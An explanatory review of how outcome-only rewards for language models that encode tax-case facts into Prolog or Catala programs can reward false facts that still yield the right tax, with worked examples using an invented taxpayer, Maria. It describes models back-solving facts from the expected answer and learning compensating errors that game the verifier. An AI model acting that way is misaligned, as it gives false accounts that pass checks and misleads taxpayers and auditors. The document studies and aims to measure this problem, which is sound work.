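# Wrong Facts, Right Answers: Back-Solved and Compensating Fact Encodings in Models Trained on Statutory Computation

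## Statutes as programs, case facts as inputs, and rewards for the final answer

Statutory computation means applying a written law to the facts of a case when the result is a number or a yes or no, such as how much income tax a household owes or whether the law treats someone as married in a given year. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, call such laws "algorithms in disguise" because each roughly defines a function from inputs to outcomes. Before a computer can run that function, someone has to write the rules as a program (the *statute encoding*) and turn the description of each case into the program's inputs, such as filing status and wages (the *fact encoding*).

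A team writes the statute encoding once and revises it when the law changes, but every new case needs its own fact encoding, which language models can now draft from ordinary prose. An obvious way to train a model to do this is to run the encoded statute on the facts the model wrote and reward the model when the result matches a known answer. But this training may also teach the model to write facts that misdescribe the case and still produce the right answer.

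### A small statute and one taxpayer

An invented statute sets tax at 10% of the wages left after subtracting a standard deduction and $2,000 for each person in the household. The standard deduction is $3,000 for a single person, $5,000 for a head of household (an unmarried person with a child at home) and $6,000 for a couple. Maria is unmarried, earns $40,000 and has one child at home.

In Prolog, a programming language built around logical rules, the statute and the case look like this:

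```
tax(P, T) :- wages(P, W), status(P, S), deduction(S, D),
             household(P, N), T is (W - D - 2000*N) / 10.
deduction(single, 3000).
deduction(head_of_household, 5000).
deduction(couple, 6000).

wages(maria, 40000).
status(maria, head_of_household).
household(maria, 2).
```

The upper block is the statute encoding, where `:-` means "if" and the capital letters are blanks to fill. The last three lines are the fact encoding. To get Maria's tax, a user enters the query `tax(maria, T)`. The Prolog engine works backwards from the query by finding the rule whose conclusion has that form, then trying to satisfy the rule's conditions one at a time. It finds wages of 40,000, a status that carries a deduction of 5,000, and a household of two. The tax is 10% of (40,000 - 5,000 - 4,000), so Maria owes $3,100.

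Programmers were already writing British and Canadian statutes in Prolog in the 1980s (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*). Merigoux and colleagues designed the language Catala for statutes, so that programs can state a general rule first and its exceptions afterwards, as legal texts usually do. Writing the French family benefits in Catala exposed a bug in the official software. Language models can also do some of this work. In *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, 2026), they turned tax forms and their instructions into programs. The best model on its own reached 66% accuracy. The system got all 51 held-out returns right when a checker compared each cell of the form against human-written software and sent errors back for repair.

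Maria's three lines are a *faithful encoding*, meaning that the narrative supports every entry and no relevant fact is missing. A case can have more than one faithful encoding. For example, a programmer could record Maria and her child as two separate people and let the program count them. The "head of household" entry is a small legal conclusion, drawn from the facts that Maria is unmarried and has a child at home. A stricter design would enter only those two facts and leave the conclusion to a rule. This design choice determines how much law the model applies outside the program.

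### What the program guarantees

Anyone can trace how the program got from Maria's three lines to $3,100. Jurayj and colleagues consider this a main advantage of a symbolic solver, because a taxpayer or auditor can inspect the logic program and be sure that its steps produced the answer. A model's written chain of thought doesn't provide that assurance, since the reasoning it shows may not have produced the answer.

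But the guarantee covers only what the program does with its inputs. If Maria's wages are entered as 50,000, the program applies the statute just as correctly and returns $4,100. It never refers to the narrative, so it can't detect the false entry. Comparing the result with the known answer of $3,100 would expose this error, but some other false descriptions of Maria also produce exactly $3,100.

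*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) passes over this limit rather quickly. It is a design argument with no experiment, and it proposes training models against a formal verifier built on an extension of Catala. It argues that reinforcement learning against a sound, deterministic verifier cannot reward an output that the verifier cannot certify, and concludes that the reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense". The premise is fine, but the conclusion depends on what the verifier certifies. In this design, it certifies that a program is well-formed, passes its tests and respects constraints such as "tax is never negative". Results then follow from the formalized rules. The paper concedes that the rules may misstate the law, which it calls the specification gap, and adds a faithfulness score based on translating the program back into prose. The paper is about encoding law, but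 the same gap exists when encoding facts. Proof that $3,100 follows from three lines about Maria does not show that those lines are true.

### SARA: a benchmark with the facts written out

SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, is the natural place to study the problem on real statutory text. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) builds it from nine sections of the US tax code, which cover the tax on individuals, marital status, dependents, exemptions and deductions, and employment. Holzenberger and colleagues edited the sections, cutting highly specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and making sure the remaining text refers only to itself. SARA's answers are therefore correct under its own statutes but often wrong under current US law.

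The statutes come with 376 hand-written cases, which average 46 words. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) describes the people in them as taxpayers named Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan.

| Question | Cases | Training | Test | How the cases came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: does this provision apply as stated? | 276 | 176 | 100 | Two stories per subsection, one where it applies and one where it does not |
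| Numeric: how much tax does this person owe? | 100 | 80 | 20 | Random pairs of the yes/no cases, merged, with contradictions fixed by hand |

The numeric answers range from $0 to $2,242,833. LegalBench, a large collection of legal tests for language models, also includes these hundred cases as a separate task, which Hazy Research's *statutory_reasoning_assessment* describes as drawn from the dataset's second version.

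SARA is useful for the present question because each case comes with a *gold answer*, the reference result, and *gold facts*, a reference fact encoding. Holzenberger and colleagues wrote the gold facts by hand in Prolog, with a vocabulary of 61 predicates. For example, the sentence "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" becomes four statements saying that a certain marriage exists, that Alice is a party to it, that Bob is a party to it, and that it began on that date. Given the gold facts, the hand-written statute program answers all 376 cases correctly, which shows that the program works well enough when its input facts are correct. Holzenberger and colleagues had not automated the step of turning prose into facts, and they warned that small mistakes there can lead to catastrophic failure.

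Jurayj and colleagues point out that the manual translations used as gold facts formalize certain facts in one way when other ways would have been viable, so a model's encoding can differ from the gold facts and still describe the case accurately.

Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021), in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*, later added more detailed annotations. They treated each subsection as a predicate with named slots, such as the taxpayer, the year, the spouse and the gross income, and annotated by hand which values fill the slots in each case. These statutes therefore also have reference values for some of the steps between the story and the final tax.

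Language models were first used in this pipeline to translate case stories into facts. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to the model, which must output only Prolog facts, with no rules or comments. For a salary, the model declares an income event, then attaches the earner, the amount and a year-end date. It must not assert anything that the statute rules compute, such as taxable income. When a story mentions the standard deduction, the model writes nothing for it, because the program supplies that amount. This stricter design leaves legal conclusions mostly to the rules, but the model can still make many errors. For example, a payment has one slot for the payer and another for the recipient, and if the model swaps them, the encoding is still valid Prolog but describes a different event.

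Jurayj and colleagues tested two setups. In one, the model received the statutes as plain text and wrote both the relevant rules and the facts, so a wrong answer could come from either or both. In the other, the model wrote only the facts for a hand-written statute program, with the five most similar solved cases as examples, so any error in the program's inputs came from the model. Both this study and the one by Kordjamshidi and colleagues score the final answer. The translators in the Kordjamshidi study got it right in about 72% to 90% of the original numeric cases. Both studies prompted existing models and did not train any on SARA.

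### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it produce outputs, scoring them, and making the better-scoring ones more likely. For language models, the score often came from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for a simpler method that replaces this second model with a checking function. The function gives an output a fixed reward if its answer is correct and zero otherwise. For the paper's two sets of mathematics problems, about 7,500 each, the function only extracted the final answer from the model's text and compared it with the reference answer. The training objective also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

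The method needs a rule for turning scores into updates. A common choice is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of outputs, 64 of them in that work. Each output gets a reward r, and its *advantage* A is that reward measured against the rest of its group:

```
A = (r - group average) / (group standard deviation)
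```

*OR Else* (2026) explains that an output has a positive advantage if its reward is above the group average and a negative advantage if its reward is below it. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned model to supply the rewards, but the formula works just as well when a program assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

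Suppose a model writes eight fact encodings for Maria, and two of them make the program output $3,100. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful encoding has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others has about -0.58. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the case. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for questions that are much too easy or much too hard.

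When the reward judges only the outcome, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in the output. Training therefore makes the lines encoding Maria's wages and her household size both more likely or both less likely, even if only one of them is right. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which scores each reasoning step separately but requires a way to judge the steps.

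### The outcome-only reward

Write e for the fact encoding that the model produces, F for the statute encoding, and y* for the gold answer. The *outcome-only reward* is then

```
R(e) = 1  if F(e) = y*
R(e) = 0  otherwise
```

For Maria, y* is 3,100, so any encoding from which the program computes 3,100 is a *passing encoding* and earns the full reward. The narrative affects the reward only through y*, which somebody worked out from the story beforehand. A faithful and an unfaithful encoding that both pass receive the same reward and, within one GRPO group, the same advantage. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any statute.

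A reward for correct answers needs a rule for what counts as correct. Jurayj and colleagues require a match to the nearest dollar. Holzenberger and Van Durme used a looser test, which accepts an amount if it misses the true figure by less than $5,000 or 10% of that figure, whichever is larger. Both are evaluation rules, but a developer could use either as a reward. The looser one is a very weak test for small tax bills. Maria's encoding, for example, would pass with any computed tax from zero to just under $8,100.

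An outcome-only reward is appealing because it requires only one reference number per case, whereas a reward for the facts requires someone to write them down or another model to judge them. *Tulu 3* and *DeepSeekMath* show on mathematics problems that training on final answers raises the share of correct final answers. In law, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared a reward for the correct final order of a court with a reward for the quality of the reasoning. Training took 18.6 hours with the final-order reward and 41.6 hours with the reasoning reward, but the reasoning reward gave better final orders. A language model judged the outputs in both runs, so this was not statutory computation with an executable program.

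## How a wrong set of facts can give the right answer

Maria owes $3,100 because $31,000 of her wages remain after the deductions, and any encoding that leaves $31,000 produces the same tax. With wages W, standard deduction D and N people in the household, an encoding passes under the correct rules when

```
W - D - 2000*N = 31000
```

The true facts satisfy this equation, and so do many false ones. Some false encodings pass because their only error doesn't affect the tax. Others pass because of *compensating errors*, whose effects on the answer cancel. The second error can be in another fact, a rule the model wrote, or the statute program itself.

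| What is wrong | Calculation | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (40,000 - 5,000 - 2 × 2,000) / 10 | $3,100 |
| The child's age | (40,000 - 5,000 - 2 × 2,000) / 10 | $3,100 |
| Status and household: single, three people | (40,000 - 3,000 - 3 × 2,000) / 10 | $3,100 |
| Status and wages: single, $38,000 | (38,000 - 3,000 - 2 × 2,000) / 10 | $3,100 |
| Household and the model's own rule: one person, $4,000 per person | (40,000 - 5,000 - 1 × 4,000) / 10 | $3,100 |
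| Household and the fixed program: three people, head-of-household deduction of $3,000 | (40,000 - 3,000 - 3 × 2,000) / 10 | $3,100 |

These results come from arithmetic on an invented statute. Most of the measurements involve other kinds of rules, many of them applied to images.

### A wrong fact that makes no difference

If Maria's child is nine and the model writes six, the tax stays the same because no rule in the statute uses the child's age. An age limit of seventeen would not expose the error either, because six and nine are both below it.

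*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of this kind in a task with pictures of simple objects. Stein and colleagues trained a network to describe the objects, and a fixed program used the descriptions to answer questions. The network recorded a large blue sphere as small, but the answer was still right because the program happened to ignore that sphere. Stein and colleagues concluded that the network had not really learned to tell large from small.

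In law, a wrong fact causes harm when another provision uses it. If the legislature adds a $500 credit for children under eight, Maria's tax computed from the stored facts falls to $2,600, although she still owes $3,100. The reward was computed under the old statute and did not depend on reading ages carefully, so other files probably contain the same mistake.

### Wrong facts that cancel under correct rules

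Recording Maria as single lowers her deductions by $2,000. Recording an extra household member offsets that loss exactly, and so does recording her wages as $2,000 lower. Both sets of facts are *collisions*, unfaithful encodings that give the same final answer as a faithful one.

The extra person offsets the wrong filing status only because the difference between the statute's head-of-household and single deductions happens to equal the allowance for one person. If the allowance rose to $2,500, Maria's true facts would give (40,000 - 5,000 - 5,000) / 10 = $3,000, while "single, three people" would give (40,000 - 3,000 - 7,500) / 10 = $2,950.

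Until the law changes, recording a head of household as single with one extra person always gives the right deductions. A head of household with N people is entitled to 5,000 + 2,000N. A single filer with N + 1 people gets 3,000 + 2,000(N + 1), which is the same amount. A model that always described unmarried parents this way would get all of their taxes right, and more training cases under the same statute would never reveal the error.

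An audit might reveal the wrong fact. An auditor who asks about the third person in Maria's household will find that there isn't one, and an auditor who compares her stated wages of $38,000 with her employer's records will find $40,000. In both cases, Maria has to explain a false entry on a return that shows the correct tax.

### A wrong fact paired with a wrong rule

If the model writes the rules as well as the facts, an error in the rules can cancel an error in the facts. In the example, it doubles the allowance to $4,000 per person but counts only Maria. Correcting just one of these errors makes the answer wrong. With the $4,000 rule and both people counted, the tax is (40,000 - 5,000 - 8,000) / 10 = $2,700. With the correct rule and one person, it is $3,300. A model that corrected the facts before the rule would therefore lose the reward.

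These two errors usually don't cancel in the next case. An unmarried father who also earns $40,000 but has two children at home owes (40,000 - 5,000 - 6,000) / 10 = $2,900. If the model again leaves out the children and allows $4,000 for the parent, it computes $3,100. The errors cancel only for parents with exactly one child, so a training set full of such families would hide them.

This structure can arise on real statutory text. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 6,232 rule-based problems that includes the SARA cases. Unlike in the original SARA, the model has to write Prolog for both the statute and the case. Dou and colleagues examined hard cases that three leading models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3) got wrong on every attempt. For the numeric tax cases, they attributed 52% of the errors to wrong facts and 35% to wrong rules when the prompt contained no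 worked examples, and 42% and 31% when it did.

So both kinds of error are common on statutes, but we can't tell from these figures how often they cancel out, because any case where they did would have counted as a success and dropped out of the analysis.

Readers should treat the benchmark's reference programs with some caution for the same reason. A language model generated them, and Dou and colleagues kept a program if it ran cleanly and its final answer matched the gold label. If a program failed, the model got one more try with its earlier code and the error feedback. People checked a sample to choose examples for later prompts. A program with compensating errors would pass the automatic filter, so anyone using these programs as gold facts should first compare them with the stories.

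### A wrong fact that offsets a bug in the program

Now suppose the model writes only the facts, but whoever wrote the statute program typed 3,000 instead of 5,000 as the head-of-household deduction. Maria's true facts now give (40,000 - 3,000 - 4,000) / 10 = $3,300. The gold answer is $3,100, so a faithful encoding earns no reward. Adding an invented third person lowers the result to $3,100 and earns the full reward. This is a passing encoding but not a collision, because the faithful encoding gives a different answer.

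This is the most damaging of the four structures for training because it is the only one in which a model that gets everything right is not rewarded. Suppose a GRPO group contains eight encodings of Maria's case, seven faithful and one with the invented person. The false encoding has an advantage of about +2.65 and each faithful one about -0.38, so the update makes the true description of Maria less likely.

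In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much one mistake in a program can matter. They used access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block a request. Across 124,416 possible situations, deleting one important rule changed the decision in 10.1%, while deleting the least important rule changed it in 2.3%. These are shares of all possible combinations, so the share of real cases affected could be quite different. But the results show that when a program is missing one rule, true facts can produce wrong answers in many situations.

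Stein and colleagues saw a model compensate for a defective program on a task that asks how two people in a short text are related. In one example, the program could not derive the answer from the correct family facts. A network trained through that program falsely recorded that Benjamin was the son of Timothy, and the program then returned the right answer. Stein and colleagues call this *symbol hallucination*. The term covers cases where several sets of inputs give the right answer, as well as cases where the program is so flawed that only wrong inputs do.

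They also checked how often the trained network's intermediate facts were correct on questions that it got right and a prompted general-purpose model got wrong. The share was 0% for family relationships, 14% for the pictures of objects and 16% for identifying leaves, where people judged the facts. This selection favours questions where an accurate description fails and a false one can help most, so the low figures don't describe the network's correct answers in general.

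Once the bug is repaired and the deduction is back at $5,000, a model that has learned to add a third person computes (40,000 - 5,000 - 6,000) / 10 = $2,900, and Maria underpays by $200. The developers would see accuracy fall after a correct repair and might well blame the repair.

### One encoding, several possible origins

The four structures describe which errors an encoding contains, but not how the errors got there. The same encoding, such as "single, three people", can arise in quite different ways.

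A wrong set of facts can give the right answer by chance. For example, a model might overlook the head-of-household rule and also count a grandmother who only visits on Sundays. The two mistakes are unrelated but happen to cancel out.

It can also arise by selection during training. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified mathematical model in which only the final output is checked. They note that later steps may compensate for an incorrect earlier one. Their main result concerns a ratio:

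```
ratio = P(pass | the model takes this step) / P(pass | it does not)
```

Training makes a step more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. Suppose the model records Maria as single 60% of the time and as head of household 40% of the time. It independently counts either two or three people, and it always gets her wages right. The correct count, two, passes only with "head of household", so it succeeds 40% of the time. A count of three passes only with "single", so it succeeds 60% of the time. The ratio for the correct count is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, so training pushes the model away from it, even if the model doesn't know the answer or intend to deceive anyone.

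The third origin is *back-solving*, where the model chooses facts because they give an expected answer. It may have found that answer in its prompt or memorized it from the dataset. From an answer of $3,100, it calculates that taxable income must be $31,000 and the deductions $9,000. It has already written "single", which accounts for $3,000, so three people must account for the remaining $6,000.

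*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes *abductive learning*, a training method designed to work backwards from the known answer. It finds the set of facts closest to the model's draft that yields that answer, and the model then trains on the corrected set. Suppose the draft for Maria is "single, two people, $40,000", which gives $3,300, but the known answer is $3,100. Any one of three changes would produce the known answer: making her head of household, adding a person, or lowering her wages to $38,000. Only the first matches her actual situation. If "closest" means the fewest changed entries, the three changes tie, and neither the target nor the rules can break the tie.

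The final answer alone doesn't show which of these histories produced it, or even whether the reasons behind it were good or bad. Arunkumar and colleagues computed exactly which features of a request determined each decision of their access policies, so they could score any explanation of a decision. They then compared explanations of known quality using a checker that looked only at the decision. The checker ranked the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance.

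The origin of a wrong fact still matters, because the remedies differ. Reading the story more accurately reduces chance errors but does little about a habit that the reward reinforces, and hiding the target helps only if the model was using it. The origin also matters legally, because the law generally treats an honest mistake on a tax return differently from a figure made up to reach a desired total. If a log shows the model solving for the number of people in Maria's household, it will be hard to present the extra person as an honest mistake.

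### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic learning have studied a very similar problem since at least 2023. In their systems, a neural network recognizes *concepts* in an input such as an image. Logical rules then compute a *label* from those concepts. Training usually checks only the label. In Maria's case, the concepts would be her filing status, wages and household size, and the label would be her tax.

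In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *reasoning shortcut* for a model that classifies its training examples correctly using concepts with the wrong meaning. They proved that a model reaches the best possible training score exactly when its concepts satisfy the rules for every training example, whether or not those concepts are true.

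The 2025 overview illustrates this with two pairs of handwritten digits, each labeled with its sum. The first pair is 4 and 5, labeled 9, and the second is 3 and 2, labeled 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right while misreading every digit. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) calls such a reading "logically indistinguishable from the correct one" when the label is the only supervision.

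Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned the idea into a count. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rules. They count every mapping α for which

```
β(α(g)) = β(g)   for every g in the training data
```

The honest mapping, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition. Any other mapping that satisfies it is a shortcut. Under Maria's statute, one shortcut is to record every head of household with N people as single with N + 1 people, and everyone else correctly.

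Their experiments show that networks do learn such shortcuts. In one test, they trained 30 near-perfect models with each of three methods on every possible pair of digits. Between 83% and 100% of the models had learned a shortcut. The share fell to zero when the network had to read each digit separately. But separate reading did not prevent shortcuts when training covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One method then scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

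Reading each fact separately would also block the "single, N + 1" habit if the training cases included people who really are single. A reader that counts people without looking at the filing status can't add a person for heads of household only, but a language model that writes the encoding line by line can adjust the household size to the status it has just written.

The original theory assumes that the rules are correct and fixed, so it covers harmless errors and wrong facts that cancel out, but not errors in the rules. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended it to models that also learn the rules. In their example, a model must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. It records each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, rather than as its value, and then subtracts the second number from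 the first. This gives the right answer for two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. If the training data contain only those pairs, the model scores perfectly, but given an even digit followed by an odd one, it returns -1 instead of 1. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*, and it is the closest match in this literature to the $4,000 allowance paired with a household of one.

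This work differs from the statutory setting in two ways. A reasoning shortcut is a consistent misreading across a whole training set, whereas a collision can be an error in a single case. Also, the networks in these experiments generally had to learn what the concepts meant from the labels, while a language model has already learned much of what "single" means. Marconato and colleagues expect this earlier training to help, but they also cite language models that reached high accuracy with badly grounded concepts, and they leave open whether the theory applies to language models at all. The count of possible shortcuts should carry over to a statute, since it depends mainly on the rules and the training cases, but there is much less reason to expect the measured frequencies to carry over.

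### If the amount is right, do the facts matter?

A tax office could reasonably object that the wrong facts don't matter, because it needed the answer $3,100 and got it. Marconato and colleagues accept a version of this objection, writing that reasoning shortcuts are not an issue if the only goal is to obtain accurate labels that respect the rules. They also report a similar result from reinforcement learning, where agents that swapped two concepts learned a single task just as well.

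Insisting on correct facts can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Marconato and colleagues supervised the concepts directly in an experiment with driving scenes, the score for the concepts rose from 39.4 to 60.5, but the score for the driving decisions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Someone who cares only about the decisions would have no reason to supervise the concepts.

But the objection holds in Maria's case only if nobody uses her encoded facts for anything except this year's tax. If a second law gave each household a heating grant of $100 per person, the encoding with a third person would give Maria $300 instead of $200. If another benefit were open only to people who earn less than $39,000, the encoding with wages of $38,000 would make her eligible, although her true wages are too high.

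In an example from the neuro-symbolic papers, a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops when it should. If the same network is reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on with people in the road. Training on a second rule as well can help prevent such mistakes. When Marconato and colleagues trained networks on both the sum and the product of the same digits, the digit-recognition score was at least 98 with all three methods, compared with about zero for the sum alone.

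A person who signs a US federal income tax return declares under penalty of perjury that, to the best of their knowledge, the whole return is true, correct and complete, not just the final figure. A prosecutor may take little interest in a false entry that cost the government nothing, but Maria would still be swearing to a household member who doesn't exist. The program's trace, which is supposed to let her check the calculation, would show correct reasoning from facts that aren't hers.

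The objection also assumes that the amounts will stay right once the model is in use. Unlike a training case, a real taxpayer's case has no gold answer, so the result can't be checked against one, and a model that learned to work backwards from the expected tax can't do so. Errors that cancel for every head of household will keep cancelling as long as the statute stays the same, but errors that cancel only for parents of one child will produce wrong bills for everyone else.

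## Estimating how many wrong encodings a reward accepts

Before training starts, a team can find out how often wrong facts would earn the reward. The statute program takes little compute to run, so the team can give it deliberately wrong facts and measure the *collision rate*, the share of them that produce the gold answer. The SARA studies score final answers, so they don't give this rate for real statutes, and most of the rates below come from arithmetic on Maria's invented statute.

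### Trying wrong facts on purpose

The basic procedure is a loop:

```
for each training case:
    run the gold facts; if they earn no reward, repair the program first
    list the plausible readings of each fact in the story
    for every combination of readings that is not faithful:
        run the statute program on it
        record whether the result earns the reward

collision rate = wrong combinations rewarded / wrong combinations run
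```

The model itself is probably the best source of plausible readings. The team can sample a few dozen encodings of each case and collect every value that appears. Filing status and family dependency deserve extra attention because Dou and colleagues name them as typical details that models got wrong on the SARA cases even when they found the right rule.

Suppose Maria's story also mentions that she earned $38,000 last year and receives $5,000 a year in child support. A careless reader might record her wages as $38,000, or as $45,000 by adding the support. With three readings each for wages, status (single, head of household, couple) and household size (one, two, three), there are 27 combinations, of which one is faithful. Three of the 26 wrong ones give a tax of $3,100:

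- single, three people, $40,000
- single, two people, $38,000
- head of household, one person, $38,000

The collision rate is therefore 3/26, or about 12%, if all 26 wrong encodings are equally likely. But the three that collide each contain two errors, and a model that is usually right will make one error far more often than two. If it gets each fact wrong 10% of the time, independently, and picks either misreading equally often, about 27% of its encodings are wrong and only 2.5% of those collide.

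No rule uses the child's age, so an encoding whose only error is the age always passes. If the age is added to the encoding and the model gets it wrong 10% of the time, the collision rate rises from 2.5% to 23%. It makes sense to report these errors separately, because the reward does not favor the wrong age over the right one.

With ten facts and three readings of each, a case has 59,049 combinations. Checking only those with one or two errors reduces the number to 200 but misses any collision that requires three or more.

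### Searching with a constraint solver

The loop can only find errors that somebody listed. A *constraint solver* takes conditions on unknown values and either finds values that satisfy them or proves that there are none. Heydari and Leowald would use one to check a statute program, for example by asking for any inputs that make the tax negative. The same tool can search for collisions. If D is the deduction for the chosen status, the conditions for Maria are:

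```
W - D - 2000*N = 31000
W is a whole number from 30000 to 50000
N is a whole number from 1 to 6
status, W and N are not all Maria's true values
```

The solver might first return "single, three people, $40,000". The team then adds a condition that excludes this solution and runs it again. After 17 solutions, the solver reports that no others exist. More than 360,000 wrong encodings fit these ranges, so random trials would find a collision only about once in 21,000 attempts.

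Real statutes have many branches, and the equation differs from branch to branch. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that explores the branches of programs written in Catala. The tool runs the program on concrete inputs and records the conditions that decided which rules applied. Then it reverses one of those conditions, uses a solver to find inputs that satisfy the new set of conditions, and runs the program again.

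In the running example, the tax rate is 20%, but 10% for incomes up to $10,000 and 15% for families with at least three children. The search eventually reaches a family with three children and an income below $10,000, for whom the two exceptions conflict. On the French housing benefits, the tool produced 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of processor time.

Goutagny and colleagues looked for crashes and contradictions in the law. To look for collisions, a team would add a condition to each branch requiring the result to equal the gold answer. This would extend their method, and how fast it would run is unknown.

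Their treatment of amounts would also need to change. Without constraints, the solver tends to propose figures such as $10,000.01, so the tool tries multiples of 100 first, then multiples of 10, then whole numbers. For collisions, it would be better to try amounts that appear in the story first, because a model is much more likely to copy last year's $38,000 than to invent $39,000.

### What makes a reward easier to satisfy

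The number of wrong encodings a reward accepts depends heavily on its tolerance for numeric answers. The table applies three scoring rules to the same 26 wrong encodings of Maria's case and counts those that earn the reward. The count includes encodings whose tax is slightly off, because they earn the same reward as those whose tax is exact.

| Answers accepted | Wrong encodings accepted, out of 26 | Collision rate if each fact is wrong 10% of the time |
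|---|---|---|
| Within $1 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Within 10% | 16 | 81% |
| Within $5,000 or 10%, whichever is larger | 26 | 100% |

The 10% rule does so badly because it accepts five of the six ways to get exactly one fact wrong, whereas the $1 rule accepts none.

All three rules have been used on SARA. Dou and colleagues accept answers within $1 of the correct amount. Kordjamshidi and colleagues require an exact match but note that some related work accepts anything within 10%. *LegalBench* (2023) uses the loosest rule, which comes from the original SARA paper. Under that rule, Holzenberger and colleagues found that answering $11,023 to every question was right for 20% of the test cases. There were only 20 test cases, so the figure is rough, but a number chosen without reading the case should not do that well.

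Exact matching can also accept wrong encodings when many inputs lead to the same amount. Jurayj and colleagues report that always answering $0 is exactly right in 5 of SARA's 100 numeric cases. Suppose tax can't be negative under Maria's statute, and a student who lives alone earns $4,000. The deductions come to $5,000, so the student owes nothing. Every encoding with wages of $5,000 or less passes, whatever it records for status and household size.

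A cap does the same for large amounts. If the statute limited the tax to $3,000, Maria would owe $3,000, and 19 of the 26 wrong encodings would give that answer. Rounding has a milder effect. With tax rounded to the nearest $100, any wages between about $39,500 and $40,500 would pass.

The reward accepts more wrong encodings on yes/no questions, because a wrong fact is caught only if it flips the answer. If a benefit is open to anyone who earns less than $50,000, wages of $38,000, $40,000 and $45,000 all produce "yes". In DEONTICBENCH, 5,832 of the 6,232 problems have only two possible answers. Dou and colleagues trained a model on such problems and gave the full reward to any program whose output matched the label.

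Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, and there it has been measured. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the right answer as

```
P(right answer | flawed reasoning) = (1 - λ)*s + λ/n
```

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's tendency to favour the right option despite its bad reasoning. This tendency is high when the wrong options are obviously wrong. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.3, flawed reasoning succeeds 40% of the time with two options and 20% with ten.

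Guo and colleagues then had a language model judge sampled responses, and people verified its judgments. Going from two options to ten lowered the rate of right answers with flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%. In a separate test on medical questions, replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones lowered the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%.

A yes/no legal question has only two possible answers, so n stays at two. But whoever writes a training case can still lower s by choosing facts so that likely misreadings change the answer. If the benefit's income limit were $39,000, Maria would be ineligible, and a model that copied last year's income of $38,000 would answer "yes" and lose the reward.

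The multiple-choice results suggest this is worth doing. Guo and colleagues trained models on two-option questions and tested them on ten-option ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% after training with the most tempting wrong option and 49.4% with the least tempting. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 47.0% and 39.9%. These were general-knowledge questions, so applying the results to statutes relies on analogy.

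### From the collision rate to the share of rewarded errors

A collision rate of 5% sounds harmless or alarming depending on how many encodings are wrong to begin with. Let u be the share of encodings that are unfaithful and c the share of those that earn the reward. If every faithful encoding passes, the unfaithful share of all rewarded encodings is

```
u*c / (u*c + (1 - u))
```

Suppose 300 of 1,000 encodings are wrong. At a collision rate of 5%, the reward accepts 15 of the wrong encodings and all 700 faithful ones, so 15 of the 715 rewarded encodings, or 2.1%, are wrong.

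| Collision rate | 10% of encodings wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 33.3% |

Jurayj and colleagues' results give some idea of which column to use. When models wrote only the facts for SARA's hand-written statute program, GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right and 8 wrong, and gave no usable answer in 5. The much smaller Qwen-32b got 42 right and 38 wrong, and gave no usable answer in 20. Among the encodings that produced an answer, about 8% of GPT-4.1's and 48% of Qwen-32b's were visibly wrong.

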